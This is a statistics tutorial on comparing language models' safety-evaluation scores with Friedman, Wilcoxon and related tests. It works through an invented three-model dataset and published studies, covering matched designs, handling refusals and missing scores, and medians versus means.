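# Comparing the safety scores of several language models with Friedman and Wilcoxon tests

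## What a scored safety evaluation of several models produces

A comparative safety evaluation tests how several language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, respond to risky requests. The evaluators collect a set of prompts and usually group them into themes by kind of risk, such as self-harm or medical dosing. They give every prompt to every model, and either human experts or another language model acting as a judge score each answer for safety. This produces a table of scores, from which the evaluators want to determine which models are safer.

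A model's average score depends partly on chance, because the prompts are a small selection from everything people might type and another selection would have given a somewhat different average. Two models that are equally safe overall can easily differ by a few tenths of a point on a dozen prompts. A statistical test estimates how likely chance in the choice of prompts is to produce a gap as large as the one observed. The Friedman test does this for three or more models, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test does it for two. Both tests suit evaluations in which every model answers the same prompts, which is common.

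Most published benchmarks leave this step out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites this figure as the share that report any statistics. The review started from 46,114 papers at six machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and an automated screen cut these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected the 445. Papers that reported only error bars counted, so the share that ran a statistical test may well be lower. The rate for safety evaluations alone could also be different, because the review covered benchmarks of every kind (only 8.1% concerned alignment) and left out what companies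 publish without peer review. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the finding does not mean all the reported differences are noise. Without an estimate of uncertainty, though, a reader cannot tell which ones are.

### One row per prompt, one column per model

The natural layout has a row for each prompt, a column for each model, and one score in each cell. Table sizes vary widely. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) assembled such tables for six safety benchmarks, with the models as rows. The largest, AIR-Bench 2024, had 82 models and 5,694 prompts, or about 467,000 cells. Evaluations that rely on human experts are far smaller. *Risk-centered benchmarking of large language models for AI-enabled counseling* (Fei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) put 35 questions about thyroid eye disease to five chatbots, which makes 175 cells.

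Software often requires the same data in "long" format, with one row per score and columns for prompt, model and score. The conversion loses no information as long as it keeps the prompt column. Without that column, the models' scores can't be matched by prompt, as the tests for shared prompts require.

A single cell can combine several measurements. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) sent 2,044 user messages about mental health to five models, three times each, and had a judge score every answer three times. This produced 91,980 scores, and they used the mean of each answer's three scores as its final score. The number of messages can also vary a lot between themes. The study had 380 messages on suicidal ideation and 139 on self-harm, but 21 on violent thoughts and 19 on risk-taking, while 1,231 showed no crisis.

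### Binary, ordinal and continuous scores

A binary score is either safe or unsafe. In *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information*, five chatbots each answered 20 prompts on hand, foot and mouth disease, and the number of safe answers ranged from 17 to 19 per chatbot.

Ordinal scores rank answers but don't fix the distance between steps. Fei and colleagues used an ordinal scale from 1 to 5, where 1 meant unsafe or misleading advice, 3 meant generic safety advice, and 5 meant a clinically safe answer with explicit warning signs where relevant. An answer scored 5 is better than one scored 4, but the definitions don't make that step equal to the step from 1 to 2, which probably matters more for a patient.

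A continuous score can fall anywhere within a range. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues averaged two judges' scores on most of the benchmarks in *HELM Safety*, a leaderboard of 24 models, and put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging tends to blur the boundary between the last two types because it turns a coarse scale into a finer one. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of nutrition advice, averaged five raters' scores for each answer on the outcomes that were not binary.

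The type of score limits the choice of test, even within one study. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* reports a binary safety score and an ordinal accuracy score on the same 53 prompts. The researchers used Cochran's Q, the counterpart of the Friedman test for yes-or-no data, for the safety scores and the Friedman test for the accuracy scores.

The direction of the scale also needs to be stated, because there is no convention. *AssurAI* (2025), a Korean safety dataset, uses a scale from 1 (risk) to 5 (safe), while *OutSafe-Bench* (2025) uses one from 0 (completely safe) to 9 (extremely unsafe). Binary codes also differ. Spagliardi and colleagues used 1 for a safe answer, and the nutrition study used 0. An analyst who merges files with opposite scales without checking can rank the worst model first.

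### Why safety scores rarely follow a normal curve

Many familiar tests assume that the scores within each group roughly follow the normal curve, a symmetric bell shape with most values near the average. A five-point scale allows only five values, with a fixed minimum and maximum. Safety scores also tend to cluster near the safe end, since most current models answer most risky prompts acceptably.

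The safety scores in Fei and colleagues' study are typical. Of the 175 answers, 23 scored 5, 126 scored 4, 24 scored 3, two scored 2, and none scored 1. They call this a ceiling effect, although the most common score was one point below the maximum. Scores in the mental health study clustered closer to the maximum, with model averages between 4.55 and 4.94 out of 5.

Percentages can be just as lopsided. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports a mean safety score of 73.2% across 20 models and ten risk domains, with a median (the middle score) of 82.2% and a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the mean) of 26.0 points. A minority of very low scores pulls the mean well below the median. A normal curve with that mean and standard deviation would place about 15% of the scores above 100%, the maximum possible score.

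How bad the crowding gets depends on the prompts. On Anthropic Red Team, one of the six benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues analysed, 67 of 77 models handled more than 95% of the prompts safely, but on three of the other five, no model did. It is therefore worth plotting the scores before assuming anything about their distribution.

### A small invented dataset

The following scores are invented, and few enough that every calculation can be checked by hand. Three models, A, B and C, answered the same twelve prompts in three themes. Scores run from 1 to 5, where 5 is the safest.

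| Prompt | Theme | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-harm | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | Self-harm | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Self-harm | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | Self-harm | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | Medical dosing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | Medical dosing | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | Medical dosing | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | Medical dosing | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | Harassment | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | Harassment | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | Harassment | 5 | 4 | 1 |
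| 12 | Harassment | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **Mean** | | **4.50** | **4.08** | **3.00** |

The table has features common in real safety data. Of the 36 scores, 25 are a 4 or a 5. All three models scored the same on prompts 5 and 9, so those rows don't help distinguish the models. Model A has the highest mean, but Model B beat it on prompts 7 and 12. Twelve prompts is also very few, since evalstats, Arawjo's statistics software for AI evaluations, reports no statistics for fewer than 15.

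### Null hypothesis, p-value and significance level

Every test starts from a null hypothesis, normally that there is no difference. The p-value is how often data at least as lopsided as the real data would turn up if the null hypothesis were true.

Models A and B make a simple example. A scored higher on six prompts, B scored higher on two, and they tied on the other four. Set the ties aside. If the models were equally safe, each of the remaining eight prompts would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. Eight tosses have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely outcomes. In 37 of them A wins six or more, and in another 37 B does. Both count, because a gap in either direction would have been equally surprising. So

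p = (37 + 37) / 256 = 0.289.

If the models were equally safe, a split this uneven would occur about 29 times in 100, so the split is weak evidence that A is better. This procedure is the sign test. It uses only the direction of each difference, while the Wilcoxon test also takes its size into account.

The p-value describes how the data relate to the hypothesis that the models are equally safe. It does not mean that this hypothesis has a 29% chance of being true, a misreading that Wasserstein and Lazar warn against in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the position the American Statistical Association adopted in 2016. A p-value also does not measure how large or important a difference is, and a large p-value can occur when a difference exists but there are too few data to reveal it.

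The significance level is the threshold below which an analyst calls a p-value statistically significant. It is usually 0.05, by custom and with little other justification. Wasserstein and Lazar recount the statistician George Cobb's remark that colleges teach 0.05 because journals use it, and journals use it because colleges taught it. They advise against basing any conclusion on the threshold alone. A 2019 editorial in one of the American Statistical Association's journals went further and recommended dropping the phrase "statistically significant". The association's *ASA President’s Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* answered that p-values and significance tests, properly applied and interpreted, "are important tools that should not be abandoned". For a safety evaluation, this means reporting the p-value itself and the size of the difference, and using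 "significant" only as shorthand.

The value 0.289 is exact, since it comes from counting every possible outcome. Counting becomes laborious with more prompts or models, so software often uses a smooth curve that approximates the true distribution. For the same eight prompts, a plain normal curve gives p = 0.157, little more than half the exact value. The standard continuity correction raises it to 0.289. The exact and approximate values nearly coincide with hundreds of prompts but can differ widely with a dozen, so a report should state which one it gives.

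### Ranks, ties and non-parametric tests

The sign test is non-parametric, meaning that it assumes nothing about the shape of the scores' distribution. Parametric tests, such as the t-test and the analysis of variance (ANOVA), assume a particular shape, usually the normal curve. Most non-parametric tests avoid this assumption by replacing scores with ranks. On prompt 1, models A, B and C scored 5, 4 and 3, so their ranks are 3, 2 and 1, with 1 for the lowest score. Prompt 11, with scores of 5, 4 and 1, gives the same ranks. Ranks keep the order of the scores but discard the distances between them, which are doubtful on an ordinal scale anyway. As a result, C's dangerous answer on prompt 11 counts no more against it than its middling answer on prompt 1.

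Tied scores each get the average of the ranks they would have occupied. On prompt 2 the scores are 5, 5 and 4, so A and B each get 2.5, the average of ranks 2 and 3, and C gets 1. On prompt 5 all three models tie, so each gets 2. Ties occur often on a five-point scale (seven of the twelve prompts here have at least one), and they complicate both the formulas and the exact p-values.

When scores are close to normal, a parametric test has somewhat more power, meaning a better chance of detecting a difference that exists. Averages over many answers also come closer to a normal curve than single scores do. *AssurAI* uses ANOVA to compare four models on a five-point scale. Its reported degrees of freedom would fit one average per model for each of 35 risk categories, and ANOVA is easier to defend on such averages than on the raw scores. For single scores on a short scale, non-parametric tests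 are the safer default. Arawjo also defaults to them, reasoning that the outputs of language models are rarely normal.

### Two questions, and the order of the analysis

A reader may want to know whether the models differ across all the prompts or within one theme. An overall average can hide low scores on a single theme. In the mental health study, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini averaged 4.55 overall but only 3.67 on suicidal ideation. Messages that showed no crisis raised the overall average, because they made up 60% of the total and averaged 4.96. In the invented data, A's lead over C is 1.75 points on self-harm, 1.25 on medical dosing and 1.50 on harassment. Each of these leads is based on four prompts, so a difference within one theme is much harder to establish than a difference across all the prompts.

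Fei and colleagues used what is now the usual method for ordinal scores on shared questions. They computed medians, then ran a Friedman test, then ran Wilcoxon tests with a correction.

1. Establish whether the scores are related samples, which an analyst can match across models by prompt, or independent samples from different prompts.
2. Describe each model's scores with the median, the interquartile range and the standard deviation.
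3. Run the Friedman test as an omnibus test, a single test of whether there are any differences among all the models.
4. If it detects a difference, compare the models in pairs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.
5. Correct the p-values of those pairs for the number of comparisons.
6. Turn to the separate themes, after checking whether each has enough prompts for a test to detect anything.
7. Consider how far the results extend to prompts that nobody tested, and how far to trust the scores themselves.

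## Deciding whether the scores are related or independent

If every model answered the same prompts, the samples are related. This depends only on how the evaluators collected the scores, so they don't need to check the scores' correlation or distribution. In the invented dataset, the scores of 5, 4 and 3 on prompt 1 are related because all three models answered that prompt. The samples are independent if each model answered different prompts. This happens when red-teamers, people who try to provoke unsafe answers, write new attacks for each model, or when the scores come from real conversations with each model's users.

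Scores are still related when the models receive different wordings of the same underlying request. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on 520 harmful requests. One of its attacks adds a string of near-gibberish to the request, found by a separate search for each model. The models therefore received different text, but an analyst can still match their scores by request.

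Conversations are harder to match across models because a user's second message normally depends on the first answer. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scripted all four user messages in advance so that they were identical for 13 models. They acknowledge that a scripted message can make little sense after an unexpected answer.

One study can produce both related and independent scores. In *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot*, Elangovan, Ong and colleagues (2025) compared five models on the same 231 questions about medicines, which gives related samples. They also remark that the model they chose did worse on a later set of 35 questions. Testing that drop would need methods for independent samples, because the two sets contained different questions.

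### Which test fits which design

| Design and type of score | Two models | Three or more models |
|---|---|---|
| Related, ordinal or continuous | Wilcoxon signed-rank | Friedman |
| Related, binary | McNemar | Cochran's Q |
| Independent, ordinal or continuous | Mann-Whitney | Kruskal-Wallis |
| Independent, binary | Fisher's exact | Chi-squared |

The tests for related samples compare the models within each prompt. McNemar's test, for instance, uses only the prompts where one model was safe and the other was not, and checks whether they split between the two models about as evenly as fair coin tosses would.

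Tests for independent samples pool all the scores. The Mann-Whitney test compares every score of one model with every score of the other and counts how often the first model's score is higher, with a tie counting as half. If the models are equally safe, this count, called U, should be close to half the number of pairs.

The Kruskal-Wallis test extends the idea to three or more models. It ranks all the scores together, adds up each model's ranks, and measures how far the sums differ. Among the 36 scores in the invented dataset, the single 1 gets rank 1, the three 2s share rank 3, the seven 3s share rank 8, the fourteen 4s share rank 18.5 and the eleven 5s share rank 31. The rank sums are 299 for Model A, 238.5 for B and 128.5 for C. With N for the total number of scores, n for the number per model and R for a model's rank sum,

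H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × Σ(R² / n) − 3(N + 1)

H = 12 / (36 × 37) × (299² + 238.5² + 128.5²) / 12 − 3 × 37 = 11.22.

Ties make H too small. The correction divides H by 1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (N³ − N), where t is the number of scores in each tied group. Here the divisor is 0.905, so the corrected H is 12.39. The chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of models) gives p ≈ 0.002.

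This is the wrong test for these scores because the three models were scored on the same prompts. The Friedman test gives p ≈ 0.0009. Model C scores so much worse than the others that both tests detect a difference, but the tests can disagree when the models' scores are closer.

### What the matching gains

Some prompts are harder than others, and a hard prompt tends to lower every model's score. An unmatched test treats this variation in difficulty as noise. A matched test removes it by looking at the difference between the models on each prompt. The formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of that difference shows how much this helps:

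Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two models tend to get their high scores on the same prompts. The larger it is, the less the differences vary, and the easier a gap is to detect.

An extreme example makes this visible. Suppose two models answer six prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the safest.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Difference |
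|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 25 | 22 | 3 |
| 3 | 38 | 34 | 4 |
| 4 | 51 | 46 | 5 |
| 5 | 64 | 58 | 6 |
| 6 | 77 | 70 | 7 |

Model A wins every time, by an average of 4.5 points. The variances are 591.5 and 504, and the covariance is 546, so

Var(A − B) = 591.5 + 504 − 2 × 546 = 3.5.

If the same scores had come from separate prompts, the covariance term would disappear and the variance would be 1,095.5. Dividing the variance by the number of prompts and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average difference, which would rise from 0.76 points to 13.5. A lead of 4.5 points would then be a third of a standard error instead of almost six.

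The signed-rank test, like the sign test, treats the direction of each difference as a coin toss. One model scores higher on all six prompts in only two of the 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns, so p = 2/64 = 0.031. In the Mann-Whitney test, Model A's score is higher in 21 of the 36 possible pairs, compared with an expected 18, and p is about 0.70.

In practice, the gains from matching are usually smaller. In the invented dataset of three models, the correlations between scores are 0.10 for A and B, 0.24 for A and C, and 0.36 for B and C. Matching reduces the variance of the difference between A and B by only about 10%. But if two models have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, a matched comparison needs roughly half as many prompts per model as an unmatched one to reach the same precision.

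### Does ignoring the matching cause false positives?

A common warning is that treating related scores as independent leads an analyst to find too many differences. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (Bhatnagar, 2026) gives this reason for avoiding ordinary ANOVA when comparing stereotyping across six prompt languages, arguing that treating repeated measurements of a prompt as independent "would inflate Type I error rates" (false positives).

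When each model answers every prompt once, treating the scores as independent usually makes a test too conservative. Suppose two models' scores have equal variances σ² and a correlation of ρ. An unmatched test assumes that the difference between the scores has a variance of 2σ², but the true variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ). When ρ is positive, the test overestimates the noise and so misses more real differences. With many prompts and ρ = 0.5, a test at the 5% level produces a false positive only about 0.6% of the time. When ρ is negative, the false-positive rate rises above 5%, reaching about 11% at ρ = −0.5. Negative correlations are possible if two models have opposite weaknesses, but positive ones are much more likely because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

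The warning does apply to a different mistake, counting several scores for one prompt *within* a condition as if they came from several prompts. An evaluator who runs each of twelve prompts three times has 36 scores per model but still only twelve prompts. Bhatnagar's data could have had this problem, because six open models responded to every prompt in every language. If a Bengali translation sharpens a stereotype, all six scores may rise together, and an analysis that treats them as independent will overstate the strength of the evidence. Bhatnagar used a mixed-effects model with a term for each prompt, which removes the effects a prompt has in every language but not those specific to one translation.

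### What published evaluations did

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* shows how much statistical power an unmatched analysis can lose. Juan Manuel Contreras calculated the percentage of safe answers each model gave in each of ten risk domains. He then compared the models with a one-way ANOVA, which ignores that all 20 were scored on the same domains. The result was F(19, 180) = 1.68, p = 0.04, where F compares the variation between models with the variation within them. Tukey's test, a standard follow-up that compares every pair, found no significant difference between any two models, even though their average scores ranged from 52.4% for Cohere's Command R to 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

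Contreras attributes this to having only ten domain scores per model. The bigger problem was probably that the one-way ANOVA treated differences between domains as noise, even though models averaged 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. He also ran an ANOVA on the domains, with F(9, 190) = 37.37. Together, the two F values imply that about 64% of the variation was between domains, 15% was between models, and 21% was explained by neither.

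Treating the domains as blocks leaves only that last 21% as noise. The F value for models then rises from 1.68 to about 6.4, with p far below 0.001. The smallest gap between two models that is significant under Tukey's test falls to about 21 points, from about 41, which was more than the whole range of the averages. On this calculation, the ten domains were enough to separate the best models from the worst. ANOVA is still a doubtful choice for percentages this lopsided, and the Friedman test would suit them better. Cochran's Q could use the safe-or-unsafe verdicts on all 226 shared prompts.

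Several other studies used unmatched tests for shared prompts because their scores were not normal. Elangovan and colleagues used Kruskal-Wallis because a three-point scale suggests non-normal data. Machado and colleagues gave a similar reason for using Mann-Whitney on harm scores from 1 to 5. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, also used Kruskal-Wallis, after finding that most of their scores failed a normality check. Non-normality is a reason to prefer a non-parametric test, but not a reason to prefer an unmatched one, since the signed-rank and Friedman tests are also non-parametric.

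The mismatch matters little when the differences are very large. Shen and colleagues gave seven models the same 40 cases in each part of their study, and their main comparison of how well the models extracted clinical facts from noisy text gave H = 155.95. The mismatch matters more when a result falls short of significance. Shen and colleagues' comparison of how consistently the models treated different demographic groups gave H = 10.11 and p = 0.120. Elangovan and colleagues found no significant difference between their chatbot and a rival, Meerkat, on 35 shared questions (p = 0.0514). A matched test might have shown a significant difference in either case, so neither result is good evidence that the models were equal.

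Binary scores raise the same issue. Shen and colleagues classed a medically fine-tuned model's judgments as biased in 13 of 40 cases, and DeepSeek's in 4 of the same 40. Fisher's exact test, which assumes independent samples, gave p = 0.027. McNemar's test, which is for paired samples, requires the number of cases in which both models' judgments were biased. If DeepSeek's 4 cases were all among the other model's 13, the exact p-value would be 0.004, and if there was no overlap it would be 0.049. The difference is significant at the 0.05 level either way, but the strength of the evidence depends on the overlap, which can't be worked out from the two totals.

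### The block depends on the question

Prompts are the natural blocks for comparing how safe models are. Some studies instead treat models as the blocks and themes or types of attack as the conditions. They use the Friedman test to check whether some kinds of prompt are harder than others for models in general.

Wang and colleagues used a Friedman test to compare ten ways in which risk can build up over a conversation, such as a user who establishes a friendship and then appeals to loyalty. They averaged each model's scores for each of the ten and treated the 13 models as blocks. The result, χ²(9) = 52.99 with p = 2.94 × 10⁻⁸, is strong evidence that the ten sets of conversations differed in difficulty, but it provides no evidence about which model is safer because the test ranks the ten averages within each model. Subtracting a full point from all of one model's scores would leave the result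 unchanged.

The choice of block also determines what the result can generalise to. With models as blocks, the result can generalise to similar models, but only on the same prompts. Wang and colleagues had ten conversations for each type of risk, so testing more models would not show whether a type is hard in general or only in those ten conversations. The 13 models also came from only four families. Related models probably fail in similar ways, so they provide less independent evidence than 13 unrelated models would.

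In *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) asked each of 11 models 20 times to rank themes such as ethics, social good and performance by importance. They averaged each model's 20 rankings before running the Friedman test, so each model was one block. Entering all 220 rankings as separate blocks would have treated each model's repeated answers as independent evidence. The result, χ²(4) = 31.54, shows that the models broadly agreed on which themes matter most.

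An analyst can also keep the models as conditions and use whole themes as blocks. In the invented dataset, this means averaging the four prompts in each theme:

| Theme | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 4.75 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Medical dosing | 4.50 | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Harassment | 4.25 | 4.00 | 2.75 |

The order is A, B, C in every theme. If the models are equally safe, there are 6³ = 216 equally likely ways to rank them across the three themes. All three rankings agree in six of these, so the exact p-value is 6/216 = 0.028. With prompts as blocks it was about 0.0009. Using themes as blocks tests whether the order of the models holds across kinds of risk, which is a more ambitious question, but there are only three themes to test it with.

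### When cells are empty

The Friedman test requires a score in every cell. Content filters, refusals and technical errors can all leave gaps, and how the evaluators fill them can determine the ranking.

Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026), in *Scam2Prompt*, gave seven models 1,377 coding requests that had led earlier models to produce code with links to malicious sites. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced such code for 12.9% of the requests and OpenAI's GPT-5 for 22.0%. But a content filter stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from answering 553 requests, compared with 24 for GPT-5. Among completed answers, the rates were 22.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24.7% for GPT-5, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Either comparison is legitimate, depending on whether the aim is to measure what a user would receive or what code the models write when they do answer.

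The simplest remedy is to drop any prompt that lacks a score from even one model. This keeps the table complete, but it can bias the result because models rarely refuse at random. In Chen and colleagues' data, one model's filter blocked 51% of the requests that explicitly named a scam site and 37% of those that did not. Dropping the blocked requests would remove a larger share of the openly suspicious ones. It would also discard at least 40% of the benchmark for all seven models.

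*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* dropped prompts for another reason. An automated check found that the judge had scored the answers to 24 of the 250 prompts inconsistently, so Contreras removed those prompts for every model. This kept the scores matched across models, but professional advice lost five of its 25 prompts while malicious use and illegal activities lost none. The remaining prompts probably overrepresent cases where safety is easy to judge.

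Another option is to score the refusal itself. Contreras counted all 85 refusals among 5,000 answers as safe. That is reasonable for a request to help with fraud, but less so for a message from someone in distress. On Wang and colleagues' scale from −2 to +2, a mechanical refusal gets 0, because it causes no clear harm but gives a young person no help. The evaluators should fix the rule before they see the results. They should apply it only to refusals, because an output can be incomplete for reasons unrelated to caution. In the *Scam2Prompt* study, 126 of GPT-5's 150 incomplete outputs had nothing to do with the filter, and these included repeated text and answers without code.

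Suppose that, in the invented dataset, a filter had blocked Model C's answers to prompts 3, 6, 11 and 12, the four on which it scored 1 or 2. Dropping those prompts would raise C's average from 3.00 to 3.63 and cut A's lead over it from 1.50 points to 1.00. Scoring the four refusals as 5 would raise C's average to 4.08, level with Model B. Evaluators who see many refusals should report the refusal rate and run the comparison both ways.

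Filling gaps with a typical score is harder to defend because it tends to make the models look more alike and treats guesses as data. Elangovan and colleagues did this when they replaced invalid grades with the most common grade.

Two relatives of the Friedman test accept incomplete tables. The Durbin test handles planned gaps. It requires that each prompt go to the same number of models, each model answer the same number of prompts, and each pair of models share the same number of prompts. With seven models and expensive human raters, for example, evaluators could give each of seven prompts to three models, arranged so that each model answers three prompts and each pair shares one. The Skillings-Mack test allows irregular gaps, such as those left by a service failure. It ranks the models that answered each prompt and adjusts for the missing ones. But it assumes that whether a score is missing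 is unrelated to what the score would have been, which is false when a safety filter blocks the most dangerous requests.

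## Describing each model's scores with the median, interquartile range and standard deviation

Before running any test, evaluators should describe how each model scored. In the invented dataset, each model has twelve scores, distributed as follows.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers scoring 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers scoring 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Answers scoring 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
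| Answers scoring 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Answers scoring 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| **Median** | **5** | **4** | **3** |
| **Interquartile range** | **4 to 5** | **4 to 4.25** | **2 to 4** |
| **Mean** | **4.50** | **4.08** | **3.00** |
| **Standard deviation** | **0.67** | **0.67** | **1.13** |

### Median and interquartile range

The median is the middle score once the scores are in order. With an even number of scores, it is the average of the middle two. Model A's sixth and seventh scores are both 5, so its median is 5.

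The interquartile range (IQR) runs from the 25th percentile to the 75th and covers the middle half of the scores. Some reports give both ends and others only the distance between them, which is 1 for Model A. A common rule finds each end by counting along the ordered scores to position

1 + p(n − 1),

where n is the number of scores and p is 0.25 or 0.75. With twelve scores, the positions are 3.75 and 9.25. Model B's ninth score is 4 and its tenth is 5, so the upper end lies a quarter of the way between them, at 4.25.

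R and Python's NumPy library use this rule by default, but SPSS uses position p(n + 1), which puts the upper end of B's range at 4.75. A third method takes the median of the upper six scores and gives 4.5. The choice makes no difference for A or C, and it usually matters less with more prompts. With a dozen scores on a five-point scale, though, two published IQRs may differ by half a point only because they were calculated with different software.

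### Mean and standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) measures how far scores typically lie from their mean:

SD = √( Σ(x − mean)² / (n − 1) )

Model C's mean is 3. Its 1 and its 5 are each two points from the mean and add 4 each to the sum of squared distances. The three 2s and three 4s add 1 each, and the four 3s add 0. The sum is 14, so the standard deviation is √(14 / 11) = 1.13. Dividing by n − 1, here 11, instead of n compensates for measuring the distances from the sample's own mean. NumPy divides by n by default, which would give 0.65 for Model A instead of 0.67.

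The mean and SD suit measurements with equal steps, such as seconds. Fei and colleagues used them for response times in their study of chatbot answers about thyroid eye disease. ChatGPT-5.2 took 52.7 seconds on average and DeepSeek-V3.1 took 55.5, but ChatGPT's times were much less predictable, with an SD of 17.3 seconds compared with 7.0 for DeepSeek. The researchers reported medians and IQRs for the experts' ratings because those ratings are ordinal.

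Extreme scores affect the mean and SD much more than the median and IQR. If Model A had scored 1 instead of 3 on prompt 12, its median would still be 5 and its IQR 4 to 5, but its mean would fall from 4.50 to 4.33 and its SD would rise from 0.67 to 1.15.

Many studies report both the mean with SD and the median with IQR. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* gives the mean and SD to allow comparison with earlier work, and the median and IQR because several of its scores were ordinal, bounded or far from normally distributed. Reporting both adds only a few columns, and readers don't have to accept one side of the long dispute over which to use.

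### The dispute over averaging ordinal scores

The objection to averaging goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who sorted measurements into nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio levels and specified the analyses allowed at each. He allowed averages only for scales with equal steps, so not for ordinal ones. According to *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, many researchers are still unsure how strictly to follow his rules.

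Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, criticise AI leaderboards for routinely treating ordinal scores as evenly spaced. They argue that this can reverse the apparent ranking, and that collecting more data can't fix it because that would only make the wrong average more precise.

*Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, a guide for researchers in medical education, takes the opposite view, citing a review of real and simulated data that found parametric tests generally work well on ordinal ratings. It also reports a more cautious view, that such tests are acceptable with at least five to ten observations per group and a nearly normal distribution, which safety scores often lack.

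The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a test can keep its false-positive rate close to 5% on ordinal scores even if the averages it compares have no clear meaning. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026), a review of methods in human-computer interaction, found continuing disagreement about totals built from several related questions, but broad agreement that single ratings should not be analysed as if their steps were equal. A safety score from 1 to 5 is a single rating, so the case for averaging it is weak. Researchers do not always follow this agreement in practice. In the 94 papers the review examined from a 2024 conference, 71 of the 257 omnibus tests on ordinal data were some form of ANOVA.

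Counting each model's answers at or below each score shows whether the spacing between scores can change how two models rank. Model A has one answer at 3 or below and five at 4 or below, while Model B has two and nine. A has no more answers than B at or below any score, so A has the higher average under any spacing that keeps the scores in order. B has a higher average than C for the same reason. If one model has fewer answers at or below some scores but more at or below others, the ranking depends on how much worse each step down is taken to be.

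Scores can also be summarized using only their order. *RbtAct* (2026), a study of AI-generated feedback on scientific papers, reports the median, the IQR, the share of ratings at 4 or above, and a "ridit" score alongside the mean. The ridit is the chance that a random score from one system is higher than a random score from all the systems pooled, with ties counting as half. In the invented dataset it is 0.68 for Model A, 0.54 for B and 0.28 for C, where 0.5 is average. *RbtAct* reached the same main conclusions whether or not it treated the ratings as evenly spaced.

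### How a good median can hide dangerous answers

Suppose a model answers 20 prompts and scores 5 on nineteen of them and 1 on the other. Its median and both ends of its IQR are 5, as if every answer had been perfect. These figures would stay the same if three more answers scored 1, because the IQR leaves out the lowest quarter of the scores, which contains the dangerous answers.

The mean can also hide a dangerous answer. The model with one dangerous answer averages 4.80, and so does a model with sixteen 5s and four 4s, whose worst answer is still good. Their SDs differ, at 0.89 and 0.41. But fifteen 5s and five 3s also give an SD of 0.89, so we can't distinguish one dangerous answer from five 3s by the SD alone. A large SD is a reason to look at the individual scores.

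Advice from other fields can mislead when applied to safety scores. *A systematic and critical review of measurement scales for evaluating gastrointestinal symptoms* describes the median as more robust than the mean when ratings cluster at one end of a scale. "Robust" means that a few unusual values barely affect it. This is useful when those values are mistakes or oddities, but in a safety evaluation they may be the main finding.

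For example, in Fei and colleagues' results, all five chatbots had the same median and interquartile range for safety, 4.00 (4.00–4.00), yet the share of answers scoring 3 or below ranged from 5.7% to 20%. No answer scored 1. The means and SDs below are calculated from the published counts.

| Chatbot | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | 3 or below | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
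| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 | 2 | 30 | 3 | 5.7% | 4.03 | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0 | 7 | 23 | 5 | 20.0% | 3.94 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 4 | 17.1% | 3.94 | 0.54 |
| Doubao | 1 | 6 | 23 | 5 | 20.0% | 3.91 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 | 3 | 25 | 6 | 11.4% | 4.03 | 0.62 |

With 35 questions, SPSS puts the lower end of the IQR at the ninth-lowest score. A chatbot could therefore have given eight poor answers without changing its median or IQR, and the two worst chatbots gave seven each.

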